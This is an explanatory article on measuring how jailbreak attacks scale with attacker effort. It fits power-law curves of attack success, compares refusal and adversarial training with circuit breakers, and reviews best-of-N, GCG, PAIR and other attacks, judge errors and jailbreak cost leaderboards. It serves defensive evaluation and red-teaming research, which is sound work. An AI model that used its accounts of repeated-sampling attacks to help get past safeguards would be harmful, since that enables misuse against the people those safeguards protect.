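# Using attacker-compute scaling curves to compare safety-training strategies

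## Two ways to train for safety, and why one success rate cannot compare them

Companies that release large language models train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a fraud. A jailbreak is an input that gets a harmful answer from a model despite that training. Early jailbreaks were crude (asking the model to play an unconstrained character was often enough), but researchers have since automated the search for them. Developers respond with more safety training or a different kind of it. To check whether the change helped, they usually attack the model and report how often the attack worked, but that figure depends on how long the attacker keeps trying. An attack curve plots attack success against the attacker's effort. Researchers can use these curves to test whether a kind of training only raises the effort needed before attacks start working, or also changes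 how much an attacker gains from trying harder.

### Jailbreaks, success rates and budgets

*SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"; Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines a jailbreak in terms of a harmful request that the model would normally refuse, a rewriting of that request into a new prompt, and a judge. The judge is a person or model that decides whether the answer counts as a success by comparing it with the original request, without seeing the rewritten prompt, which may look nothing like what the attacker wants.

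The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of harmful requests in a test set for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. Without further detail the figure usually refers to a single attempt per request. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, write this as ASR@1 and generalize it to ASR@N: the attack success rate when the attacker may make N attempts at each request and one success is enough. Take a test set of K requests, and let s_ij be 1 if attempt j at request i succeeds and 0 if it fails. Then

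ASR@N = E[ (1/K) Σ_i max(s_i1, ..., s_iN) ]

where E stands for the average over the randomness in the attack, the model and the judge. Extra attempts can raise this number or leave it where it is, never lower it.

N, the number of attempts, is one example of an attacker budget, which is whatever the attacker spends. Attempts are the easiest unit to picture, and the formulas below use them. In other attacks, the attacker spends optimization steps, worked examples in the prompt, computation, money or hours of human labor.

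### Covering the data or targeting the mechanism

Data-coverage training adds examples of harmful requests and attacks, paired with the desired response. Refusal training is the simplest form. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses a version that trains the model toward a harmless completion of each harmful prompt and away from a harmful one. Preference training starts from human comparisons of safe and unsafe answers and makes the preferred kind more likely. Adversarial training adds the attacks themselves to the data. A standard example is R2D2, from *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark of harmful requests and automated attacks. In R2D2, an optimization attack keeps producing new adversarial prompts during training, and the model learns to refuse them. All of these methods assume that the training examples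 are similar enough to what attackers will eventually send. When developers find a gap in the examples, they add more to cover it.

The objective in mechanism-targeting training acts on the internal representations that underlie harmful output, whatever prompt produced them. (Representations, or activations, are the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes text.) In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) keep one copy of the model frozen and train a second. On harmful text, the loss is the cosine similarity between the two copies' representations, with negative values set to zero, so training pushes the new representation toward a right angle with the old one. On ordinary text, a different loss penalizes any distance between the two. If this works, a model that begins a harmful answer cannot finish it. Latent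 adversarial training, the method that Sheshadri and colleagues study, adds a small perturbation to the hidden activations to steer the model toward a harmful completion, then trains the model to give the harmless completion anyway, without requiring anyone to find a prompt that would cause the perturbation.

Zou and colleagues argue for working on representations because they think adversarial training protects poorly against attacks it did not include. In their tests, an R2D2 model gave harmful answers to 7.8% of requests under the type of attack used in its training, and to 68.7% under a different automated attack. They reason that the representation behind a harmful answer does not depend on which attack caused it, so a defense that acts on the representation should hold against attacks nobody has thought of yet.

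The two strategies overlap, because mechanism-targeting training needs example data too. Circuit breakers require one set of texts that evoke the harmful representations and another set whose representations should stay as they are, and Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the result depends largely on how precisely the data evokes its target. They claim only that the developer can cover a well-defined set of harmful outputs instead of foreseeing every prompt. That still leaves a coverage problem, though probably a smaller one, since there are far more ways to ask for a thing than there are things to ask for. Latent adversarial training is even harder to assign to one strategy. Sheshadri and colleagues apply the attack inside the model, but they train on triples of a prompt, a harmful completion and a harmless one, they add their method on top of refusal training, and their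 loss still scores the output text. If a circuit-broken model does better than an adversarially trained one, the reason could therefore be the training objective or the data.

### What a single success rate hides

If a developer trains one model each way, a single success rate may not show which is safer. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models asked for a defamatory article about a public figure. One writes it immediately, while the other refuses nine times and gives in on the tenth attempt. With a budget of ten attempts, the attack success rate is 100% for both models, even though the second took ten times as much effort. Classical computer security avoids this problem by rating a system by its work factor, the effort an adversary needs to break it. Ehghaghi and colleagues apply the idea to language models by reporting how much computation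 an attack needs before it succeeds half the time.

A small budget misleads in the other direction. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) attacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet by repeating each request with random variations. The attack got harmful answers to 41% of requests within 100 attempts and to 78% within 10,000. A reader who has only one of these figures cannot work out the other.

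A single attack success rate may not put models in the right order, because the rates can rise differently as the attacker makes more attempts. Feng and colleagues ran two attacks against GPT-4.1-mini, and the one that did worse on a single attempt had overtaken the other by the fifteenth. They compared two attacks on one model, but the ranking of two defended models under one attack could mathematically reverse in the same way.

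### The curve, its intercept and its exponent

For repeated sampling, Hughes and colleagues found that a two-parameter curve fits the success rates of many models fairly well:

-log(ASR@N) = a N^(-b)

The logarithm is the natural one. The left side is zero when every request in the test set has yielded a harmful answer, and it grows as the attack does worse. Taking logarithms once more turns the curve into a straight line:

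log(-log(ASR@N)) = log a - b log N

The intercept a is the level of the fitted curve at the smallest budget, N = 1, where ASR@1 = e^(-a). If a is 5, the success rate on the first attempt is about 0.7%. The exponent b determines how fast the curve changes with budget. Every tenfold increase in N divides the left side by 10^b, which is about 2 when b is 0.3.

A defender wants a to be large and b to be small, since extra attempts help the attacker less when b is smaller. The safer model has the higher line on the straight-line plot, where the vertical axis measures the attack's failure, but the lower curve on a plot of the success rate. Below, "the curve" always means the success-rate curve, so "lowering" it means increasing a and "flattening" it means decreasing b.

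At b = 0, the attacker gains nothing from persistence. If b is above zero, however small, the success rate under the formula approaches 100% sooner or later. This is an assumption of the formula, not a finding about models. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues) studies an attack that fills the prompt with examples of compliance. It adds a constant to its version of the curve, which allows the curve to level off short of certain success.

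### The cost to breach

What a defender would most like to know is how much an attacker has to spend. The cost to breach is the attacker budget needed to reach a stated success rate s, and it follows from the formula in a few steps. Put s in place of ASR@N:

-log s = a N^(-b)

Multiply both sides by N^b and divide by -log s:

N^b = a / (-log s)

Then raise both sides to the power 1/b:

N = (a / -log s)^(1/b)

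Now some invented numbers. Let a = 5, b = 0.3 and s = 50%. Since -log 0.5 is 0.693, the fraction in the brackets is 7.21, and raising it to the power 1/0.3 gives about 725 attempts per request. (The exponent is not far-fetched. A line through the two Claude 3.5 Sonnet figures above has a b of about 0.28.)

Suppose one defense doubles a and leaves b alone. The number of attempts needed for a breach rises by a factor of 2^(1/0.3), or roughly 10, to about 7,300. A different defense leaves a alone and halves b to 0.15. That doubles the exponent 1/b, which squares the original number of attempts, bringing it to about 526,000. The table shows results for the three imaginary models as the budget grows.

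| Attempts per request | Starting model (a = 5, b = 0.3) | Doubled intercept (a = 10, b = 0.3) | Halved exponent (a = 5, b = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.005% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 8.2% | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| 100 | 28.5% | 8.1% | 8.2% |
| 1,000 | 53.3% | 28.4% | 17.0% |
| 10,000 | 72.9% | 53.2% | 28.5% |
| Cost to breach at s = 50% | 725 | 7,300 | 526,000 |

On the first attempt, the model with the halved exponent is no better than the starting model, so a developer who tested only at that budget would conclude that the defense was useless. At ten attempts it still looks about four times worse than the model with the doubled intercept. The two curves, 5 N^(-0.15) for the halved exponent and 10 N^(-0.3) for the doubled intercept, cross at about 102 attempts. Beyond that, the model with the halved exponent performs better by a growing margin. Two developers who tested at 10 and 1,000 attempts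 would therefore pick different defenses, even though both had sound data.

The comparison also depends on the share of requests the attacker wants to succeed on. Doubling the intercept multiplies the number of attempts needed by 10, whether the target is 10% or 90%. Halving the exponent squares that number, which makes a much larger difference at high targets. At a target of 10%, the starting model takes 13 attempts and the model with the halved exponent takes 176, not much more than the 134 needed with the doubled intercept. At a target of 90%, the starting model takes about 387,000 attempts and the model with the halved exponent takes about 150 billion.

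That last number shouldn't be taken literally, because it extends a straight line on a logarithmic plot far beyond the 10,000 attempts at which Hughes and colleagues stopped. Whether the line is straight is also disputed. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) finds that the exponent b drifts as N grows, so a fixed b is an approximation over some range of budgets. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) finds that strong attacks on weaker models bend the line, because they succeed much faster than a power law predicts. An extrapolated estimate of the attempts needed for a breach is therefore only as good as the assumption that b stays constant, and a small error in b becomes a large error in N because the formula for N has b in the denominator of an exponent.

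### The hypothesis

Anil and colleagues judged defenses by whether they changed the intercept or the exponent. In their view, a defense that raises the intercept but leaves the exponent unchanged only postpones the point at which the attack starts working, and the ideal defense would bring the exponent close to zero. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary of the same work, says that training the model to refuse prompts that looked like the attack "merely delayed the jailbreak".

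Delaying an attack has some value. Anil and colleagues concede that a higher intercept might be enough for a model that accepts only prompts of limited length, since the attacker runs out of room before the attack works. But they worry that intercept gains are easy to undo. An attacker who combines two attacks can push the intercept back down, and the compute needed to breach the model then falls by as large a factor as the defense had raised it. This argument is good but incomplete, because it assumes that a second attack will leave an improved exponent unchanged.

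In a December 2024 comment on the forum post *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, which announced the repeated-sampling study, a reader asked whether any defense changes the exponent under repeated sampling. The reader had heard at a conference that defenses against many-shot attacks shift the curve downward without changing its exponent. Hughes, the study's first author, replied that circuit breaking changes the exponent "a bit", unlike adversarial training on many-shot attacks.

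That exchange suggests the general hypothesis that covering more data lowers the curve, while removing a mechanism flattens it. Each half has a plausible explanation. An added example teaches the model to refuse similar prompts, which makes the average attempt less likely to succeed, but an attacker who keeps varying the prompt will eventually find one the examples don't cover. If training has instead disabled an internal step that every harmful answer passes through, new prompts should not help, and the thousandth attempt should be little more likely to succeed than the first. This second explanation assumes that all harmful answers share that step, but a model may have more than one internal route to a harmful answer, and training can only disable the ones that its data evoked.

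Even a clear confirmation would not settle what it means for a strategy to scale. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) draws the same contrast between a coefficient and an exponent, but for the effort developers must spend to keep a model safe as it grows. It also points out that attack curves describe scaling with the attacker's effort, not with model size. A defense could therefore produce a flat attack curve on one small model and still require more effort than developers can spend on a large one.

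The hypothesis is at least falsifiable. It would be less plausible if b fell as an adversarially trained model's training set grew, or if a circuit-broken model's line ran parallel to the line for the model it started from.

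## Choosing the attack, the unit of budget and the judge

Testing that hypothesis requires an attack curve for each model. To draw one, a researcher has to choose an attack, a unit for the attacker's budget and a judge for the answers. Each choice can change the exponent, so an apparent difference between two kinds of safety training may come from how the researcher measured them.

### Counting attempts

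The natural unit of budget depends on the attack. OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) uses four: prompt length for a many-shot attack, queries for an attack run by another language model, optimization steps for an attack on the model's numerical inputs, and planted instructions for an attack through a website. Each unit works for its own attack, but a curve measured in steps can't be plotted on the same axis as one measured in queries.

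He, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fair ASR* for counting calls to the target, the model under attack. Every attack has to call the target, and anyone can count the calls. Companies also ration calls by limiting how fast a user can send requests and sometimes suspending accounts that keep sending suspicious ones. The count includes calls that end in refusals and any calls an attack makes to warm up, and a batch request for ten answers counts as ten calls.

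A count of calls to the target model leaves out the attacker's own work. Many automated attacks use a second language model to write their prompts, and He and colleagues count calls to that model separately. TAP, which grows and prunes a tree of candidate prompts, called its attacker model about 50 times on average when allowed 20 target calls per request. ReNeLLM, which rewrites requests, looked by far the most efficient of the automated attacks by target calls, using about four per request with up to 100 allowed. But it may rewrite a prompt several times before sending it, and the target-call count omits those rewrites. The count also omits the length of the texts, the price of a call and the labor of writing templates by hand.

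### Counting operations

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure different attacks on the same scale by counting floating-point operations (FLOPs), the additions and multiplications a computer performs. A forward pass, which runs a text through the model once, takes about 2PL operations, where P is the model's parameter count and L is the number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A backward pass, which works out how changes to the input would affect the output, takes about twice as many.

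They apply this to three attacks. JailBroken puts the request into one of eight ready-made templates, picked at random. PAIR has an attacker model rewrite the prompt after each failure. GCG is an optimization attack that needs access to the target's weights. It adds a string of tokens to the request and improves the string step by step. The operations for one step of each are:

JailBroken: 2 P_target L_answer + 2 P_judge L_judge

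PAIR: the same, plus 2 P_attacker L_attacker

GCG: (128 + 3) × 2 P_target L_prompt + 2 P_target L_answer + 2 P_judge L_judge

L_answer is the length of the target's answer, L_judge and L_attacker are the lengths of the texts that the judge and attacker process, and L_prompt is the length of the request with its added string. The 128 is the number of candidate strings GCG tries at each step, and the 3 covers the backward pass with some overhead.

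Suppose the target and the judge have 8 billion parameters each, the answer has 250 tokens, the judge reads 2,000 tokens and the GCG prompt has 100, all of which are typical of the study. A JailBroken step then takes 36 trillion operations and a GCG step about 246 trillion, so the compute in "one step" can differ sevenfold between attacks. The judge accounts for 32 of the 36 trillion, which is odd in a measure of attacker effort because a human attacker could read the answer instead.

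The study's totals are lower than this arithmetic gives. For one model of this size, Ehghaghi and colleagues report that JailBroken needed 9.2 trillion operations to succeed half the time, which is fewer than a single step requires. Their ratio between GCG and JailBroken on that model is 6.4, close to the 6.8 from the formulas, so the ratios are safer to use than the totals.

To draw what they call a risk-compute curve, they vary the number of queries the attacker may make. At each limit, they plot the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded against the average number of operations per request. An attack stops when it succeeds, so easy requests lower the average. The compute to 50% risk is the lowest average number of operations at which the attack has succeeded on at least half of the requests. This is a version of the cost to breach, and it counts as infinite if the attack doesn't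 succeed on half of the requests within the allowed queries.

Switching from attempts to operations doesn't necessarily change the exponent. If every attempt costs c operations, then N attempts cost C = cN, and substituting N = C/c into the formula from the previous section gives

-log(ASR) = a c^b C^(-b)

The intercept is different but b is the same. If an attack instead resends the whole conversation with each new attempt, the second attempt takes twice as much compute as the first and the third takes three times as much, so the total grows roughly as N². N is then proportional to the square root of C, and the exponent becomes b/2. The model would look much more resistant to repeated attempts even though it had not changed. Exponents are therefore comparable only if they are measured with the same unit of budget, or come from attacks whose compute per attempt stays constant.

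Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, also measure the attack budget in operations. They compare four families of attack: optimization, self-refinement (where a model keeps rewriting the prompt), sampling many candidates and selecting from them, and genetic algorithms, which breed new prompts from earlier ones. Prompting-based attacks tended to achieve more success per operation than optimization did, which agrees with the other study, where GCG needed many operations.

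Wang and colleagues fit a saturating exponential to their data. In its simplest form, such a curve is

success = S_max (1 - e^(-C/C_0))

where S_max is a ceiling and C_0 sets how quickly success approaches it. There is no b in this formula. A defense can lower the ceiling or slow the approach, and lowering the ceiling is something the power law can't represent, because it always ends at 100%. Whether a defense "improves the exponent" thus depends partly on which family of curves the researcher fits.

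### What the operation counts found

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested ten open-weight models on 200 requests from HarmBench and 100 from a similar benchmark, JailbreakBench. They repeated every run with ten random seeds. The attacker could make at most 10 queries per request. Four of the models are successive stages of Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model. The base model has had no instruction training. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example answers, preference training teaches it to favor the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning finally rewards answers that a program can check. The table gives the compute to 50% risk on HarmBench, in trillions of operations, with the attack success rate after 10 queries in brackets.

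| Tulu 3 stage | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59 (100%) | 11 (100%) | 9 (100%) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | not reached (31%) | not reached (42%) | 52 (50%) |
| Preference training | 521 (52%) | 80 (75%) | 41 (67%) |
| Reinforcement learning | 504 (54%) | 72 (79%) | 26 (90%) |

The model was hardest to break after supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages undid part of the gain. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained too few attacks, and that rewards for checkable answers can displace careful refusal. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't test either. The "not reached" entries are also less dramatic than they look, because PAIR reached 42% against the fine-tuned model and a threshold of 40% would have produced a number.

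Counting operations can also make a large model look more robust than it is. Between the 0.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, a model family from Alibaba, the compute to 50% risk rose 20-fold under GCG and 2.8-fold under JailBroken. Ehghaghi and colleagues read this as strong protection against the expensive attack and little against the cheap one. But larger models take more operations to run. By the formulas above, a GCG step against the larger model costs about five times as much, whereas a JailBroken step, which mostly consists of judging, costs about 10% more. Without that effect, the increases are roughly fourfold and 2.5-fold, which is a much smaller gap. (Some of it is real, since the success rate after 10 queries fell from 99% to 73% under GCG and only to 94% under JailBroken.)

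This problem mostly disappears when the two kinds of safety training being compared use the same base model, because a call to either version uses about the same compute. Counting attempts is then accurate enough, and simpler. The study can't provide a reliable exponent, because ten queries cover only a single factor of ten, and the curves for the two invented defenses in the previous section didn't cross until about 102 attempts.

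### One attempt, dollars and expert hours

Organizations that test commercial models use simpler measures. The security company Gray Swan publishes its test results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 54 models and reports how likely their safeguards against chemical and biological misuse are to break within one attempt. In November 2026, the figures for chemical misuse were 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

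A 1.4% success rate is hard to interpret when an attacker can keep trying. If every request had the same 1.4% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, 50 attempts would succeed on about half of the requests. If instead 1.4% of requests always worked and the rest never did, 50 attempts would still succeed on only 1.4% of them.

FAR.AI, a safety research organization, measures the attacker's budget in money. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would pay for a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across a range of harmful requests, in chemistry, biology or cybersecurity. FAR.AI found none below an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300.

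Dollars are easy to understand and include price differences that a count of attempts ignores, but they also change for reasons unrelated to safety. If a company halves the price of its model, an attack costs half as much and the model appears half as secure. The $14,000 is also a floor for only one set of attacks, and a skilled attacker might pay far less. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's head Adam Gleave explained that the team ran about 1,500 combinations of mostly public jailbreaks and deliberately left out attacks that learn from each refusal.

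Expert time does include that kind of learning. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how long its specialists needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) reports that the second system took about 40 times as much effort. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) gives the increase as minutes to several hours. Once found, the two jailbreaks worked about equally well, so comparing their success rates would not have shown the improvement. As of late November 2026, AISI's blog listed no newer edition of the report.

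An expert's time is still a noisy measure. A different specialist might have needed a day or ten minutes, and better tools can make the same search much shorter. In February 2026 AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. With such a tool, compute replaces some of the expert hours. The 40-fold figure also describes whole systems with all their safeguards, so it doesn't isolate the effect of safety training. Like the one-attempt rates and the dollar estimates, it is a single point on a curve, which isn't enough to compute an exponent.

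### Why one attack is not enough

Testing with only one attack can make safety training look successful even when it has made the model more vulnerable to another. Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version with additional safety training by reinforcement learning. Under PAIR, the extra training helped. The attack success rate after 10 queries fell from 98% to 75%, and the compute needed to reach 50% risk rose from 31 to 45 trillion operations. Under GCG, the success rate rose from 36% to 67%, and the attack, which had never reached 50% risk against the original model, now reached it after 189 trillion operations. The training made little difference under JailBroken, where the success rate was 86% before and 83% after.

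Ehghaghi and colleagues point out that the safety training used adversarial prompts in ordinary language, while GCG finds strings of tokens that nobody would write. This would explain why the training didn't help against GCG, but not why the model became easier to break than before, which the study leaves unexplained.

In the PAIR result, the original model was safer at low compute, and the safety-trained model became safer only at higher compute. The ranking of defended models can therefore change as the budget grows, which in the previous section was only a prediction from the formula.

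Success rates against a single model can differ even more sharply between attacks. He and colleagues ran 11 attacks with up to 100 target calls per request. Against OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, Rainbow Teaming, which builds up an archive of varied attack prompts, succeeded on none of the HarmBench requests, while ReNeLLM succeeded on 97%. Both attacks succeeded on more than 95% against the small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so Rainbow Teaming's results there did not predict its failure on gpt-oss-120b.

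Like Feng and colleagues, He and colleagues saw the ranking of two attacks reverse as the budget grew. Against the Llama model, TAP had a success rate of 60.5% after five calls, compared with 43.5% for best-of-N sampling. After 100 calls, TAP had reached 91.5% and best-of-N sampling 96.0%. Attackers can choose their attack, so a defender should care about the highest success rate that any attack reaches at each budget. A curve of those highest rates may follow one attack at small budgets and another at large ones, and a single exponent fitted to it would describe neither. It makes more sense to fit each attack separately and check whether the defense improves the exponent for all of them.

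Some attacks produce a flat curve only because they run out of new prompts. A set of eight fixed templates produces no new results after the eighth call if the target always gives the same answer to the same prompt. He et al. therefore report the success rate of such attacks after the last template. Ehghaghi et al. found a similar plateau when they optimized GCG strings on a small Qwen model and then tried them on a larger one. Success rose quickly and stopped at 15%. A reader who saw only these curves might mistakenly think the target had withstood a persistent attacker.

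Other attacks change the shape of the curve. Halder and colleagues found that strong injected prompts made attack success grow exponentially with the number of samples, instead of following a power law. An exponent therefore describes a model under a particular attack. The attacks in these comparisons also don't adapt to the defense, and adaptive attacks may find weaknesses that no general-purpose set of attacks exposes.

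The model that writes the prompts also matters. In *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) tested more than 500 pairs of attacker and target models and put the attacker's ability on the horizontal axis. They measured ability by the share of questions a model answers correctly on a general knowledge benchmark. They converted each share q to its logit, log(q / (1 - q)), and subtracted the target's logit from the attacker's to get the gap between them. If the attacker scores 60% and the target 80%, the logits are 0.41 and 1.39, and the gap is -0.98.

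Attack success follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against this capability gap. It drops sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker, although some early Llama models don't fit the pattern. The choice of attack also shifts the result. The gap doesn't measure attacker compute, and the curve's slope is unrelated to b, but the curve suggests that results in the other studies may depend on their attacker model. He et al. and Ehghaghi et al. both used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, to write prompts. Against a much stronger target, a low success rate may mostly reflect the weakness of that attacker. A fixed attacker would also make each new generation of models look safer, even if real attackers were improving just as fast.

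Even with a fixed attack, two curves could differ only because they use different mixes of requests. For Qwen3-4B-SafeRL under JailBroken, reaching 50% risk took about five times as much compute for harassment, the category that needed the most, as for cybercrime, which needed the least. Wang and colleagues found that misinformation is typically easier to obtain than other kinds of harm.

### How the judge's mistakes add up

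A judge that is wrong once in a hundred answers sounds reliable. Under repeated sampling it isn't, because the attacker needs only one success and the judge gets a new chance to make a mistake with every attempt. If the judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless answers, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success in N attempts is

1 - (1 - f)^N

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) works this out for a judge with a 1% error rate and 50 attempts per request. The chance that all 50 verdicts are correct is 0.99^50, or 60.5%, so the judge would report success on 39.5% of requests even if the model had refused every time. The table extends the calculation for a perfectly safe model.

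| Attempts per request | Apparent success, judge wrong on 1% of answers | Apparent success, judge wrong on 0.1% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63.2% |

These numbers could easily be mistaken for a real attack curve. Between 1 and 10 attempts, the 1% column has an exponent b of about 0.29, nearly the same as the 0.3 of the starting model in the previous section. Between 10 and 100 attempts, b rises to 0.71, so a longer curve would look suspiciously steep. This steepening is a weaker sign of judge error if the judge makes more mistakes on some requests than on others, because the curve then bends less.

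The judge's false positives also distort results most for the best defenses. Most requests to a weak model produce a real success before the judge has had many chances to err, but when a model almost never complies, nearly all of the apparent successes may be false positives. If a method did bring the exponent close to zero, an error-prone judge would hide it.

Missed successes do less damage. Suppose the judge recognizes only half of the harmful answers, at random. When successes are rare, the attacker then needs about twice as many attempts for the same measured success rate. Replacing N with N/2 in the formula turns a into a × 2^b and leaves b alone. The defense looks better than it is, but by its intercept. (If the judge always misses a certain kind of harmful answer, more attempts won't help and the curve may level off too early.)

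In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues showed how much the choice of judge can matter. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an older open-weight model, without any jailbreak, collected 100 answers to each, and scored the answers with three judges. The attack succeeded on 100% of the requests under a keyword check that counted every answer without a familiar refusal phrase as a success. A trained classifier gave a rate of 80%. A larger language model that checked whether the answer refused, how specific it was and how convincing gave 50%. One of the researchers also read through the answers informally and put the rate at about 42%.

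Some of the answers that passed the keyword check were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. Such a check can bias the comparison between training strategies. If a circuit-broken model breaks off into nonsense without producing a refusal phrase, the check would count the defense's success as a failure, whereas it would count a polite refusal from a model trained on such refusals as a success.

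With one answer per request, all three judges put the attack success rate at 0%. When someone simply asked 100 times, half of the requests, or slightly fewer, got a harmful answer even by the lower figures. The study is small, though, and Nguyen and colleagues neither repeated the complete experiment nor validated the third judge independently.

The choice of judge can change the order of two attacks as well as the height of their curves, so ranking the judges from lenient to strict would be too simple. For attacks that translate the request into a rarely used language, the success rate across three models was 96.0% by keywords and 2.7% by the larger language model. Many of the answers only translated the request back into English. For an attack built on nested fictional stories, the success rate was 0% by the classifier and 37.3% by the larger model.

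Many attacks contain an internal judge, whose scores determine which prompt to try next or when to stop. Its effect may be smaller. Panfilov and colleagues found that changing the internal judge changed which prompt the attack selected as its best, but not how often at least one of 25 attempts succeeded. Using the same model to grade the final results is a problem, because the attack may have learned to score well with that model. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that two of their eight attacks have this flaw.

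False successes take fairly little work to catch. The attack success rate requires only one real success per request, so a person or a better judge needs to review only the flagged answers. If a study stopped the attack at the first flagged answer and that answer turns out to be harmless, the attack has to resume from there, because there are no later answers to show whether another attempt would have worked.

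## Collecting the outcomes and fitting the curve

An attack that stops at its first success also throws away information that a good fit needs. If the money allows, it is better to make the same number of attempts at every request and carry on after one works. For repeated sampling, the whole procedure is as follows:

1. Choose K harmful requests, and use the same ones for every model in the comparison.
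2. Make n independent attempts at each request.
3. Count the successes on each request. Call the count c_i for request i.
4. Estimate ASR@N for budgets up to n.
5. Fit a curve to the smaller budgets only.
6. Extend the curve to the larger budgets and check it against the success rates measured there.

### From counts to success rates

The obvious way to estimate ASR@N is biased, giving estimates that are too low on average over many repetitions of the experiment. For example, if 2 of 100 attempts at a request succeeded, this method estimates p, the chance that one attempt at that request succeeds, as 2%. It then estimates the chance of at least one success in 10 attempts as 1 - 0.98^10, or 18.3%.

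Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, use an unbiased formula that comes from research on code-writing models:

estimate for request i = 1 - C(n - c_i, N) / C(n, N)

C(n, N) is the number of ways to pick N attempts out of n, and the fraction is the share of those picks that contain no success. For a request with 2 successes in 100 attempts, the estimate at N = 10 is 19.1%. The average of these estimates over all requests is the estimate of ASR@N.

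The difference is small here, but the obvious method fails badly when N is much larger than n. If a request has a p of 0.5%, the first 100 attempts will all fail about 61% of the time, and the obvious method then predicts that no number of attempts will ever work. Yet the probability that at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed is 99.3%. The unbiased formula only works for N up to n, so larger values of N require a fitted curve.

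Stopping each run at the first success also introduces bias. If the first success comes on attempt t, the obvious estimate of p is 1/t. For a request with a true p of 1%, that estimate averages 4.7%, because a few lucky early successes raise the average. Using such estimates for a whole test set raises the small-budget end of the curve and makes the exponent look smaller than it is. However, stopping early saves many attempts, since a request that works half the time needs about two instead of thousands.

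### The best-of-N study

In December 2024, Hughes and colleagues published the founding study of these curves for repeated sampling. They took 159 requests from HarmBench, leaving out those that involve copyright or come with extra context. They tried each request up to 10,000 times, with small random changes to the text every time, and stopped when an attempt succeeded. GPT-4o judged the answers, and people then checked every answer it had flagged.

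The table shows the success rates for six models at three budgets. The last two columns are the intercept a and exponent b that Schaeffer and colleagues later fitted to data from the same study.

| Model | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64.1% | 85.1% | 94.9% | 3.64 | 0.492 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 65.8% | 84.8% | 92.5% | 2.63 | 0.448 |
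| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 74.4% | 88.7% | 3.64 | 0.395 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.2% | 62.7% | 78.0% | 3.44 | 0.312 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18.4% | 41.6% | 63.5% | 6.16 | 0.303 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.1% | 29.6% | 49.7% | 6.30 | 0.256 |

Hughes and colleagues describe the exponent as consistent for many models and the intercept as varying significantly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash fit that description. Their exponents are nearly equal, but Flash needed ten times as many attempts as Sonnet to reach nearly the same success rate. Flash reached 42% at 1,000 attempts and 64% at 10,000, while Sonnet reached 41% at 100 and 63% at 1,000.

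"Consistent" overstates how similar the six models' exponents are, since the largest is nearly twice the smallest. Making ten times as many attempts divides -log(ASR@N) by 3.1 for GPT-4o mini but only by 1.8 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The fitted values are also approximate, since putting them back into the formula gives success rates one to six percentage points above the measured ones.

The straight line doesn't fit every model. GPT-4o's curve bends slightly downward, so the attack improved faster than a power law. The curve for Claude 3 Opus levels off at large budgets, but only because the attack had stopped at flagged answers that the human reviewers later rejected.

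### Forecasting larger budgets

A full run of 10,000 attempts cost between $321 for GPT-4o mini and $3,428 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, including the judge. A reliable forecast from a shorter run would save most of that, so Hughes and colleagues fitted the line to the first 1,000 attempts and extended it to 10,000. On text, the forecasts were off by 4.4 percentage points on average. Success rates for the six models in the table rose by about 15 points over that range, so a forecast of no change would have been much less accurate. The forecasts were off by 6.3 points for requests shown as images and 2.5 points for spoken requests, where the longest runs had 7,200 attempts.

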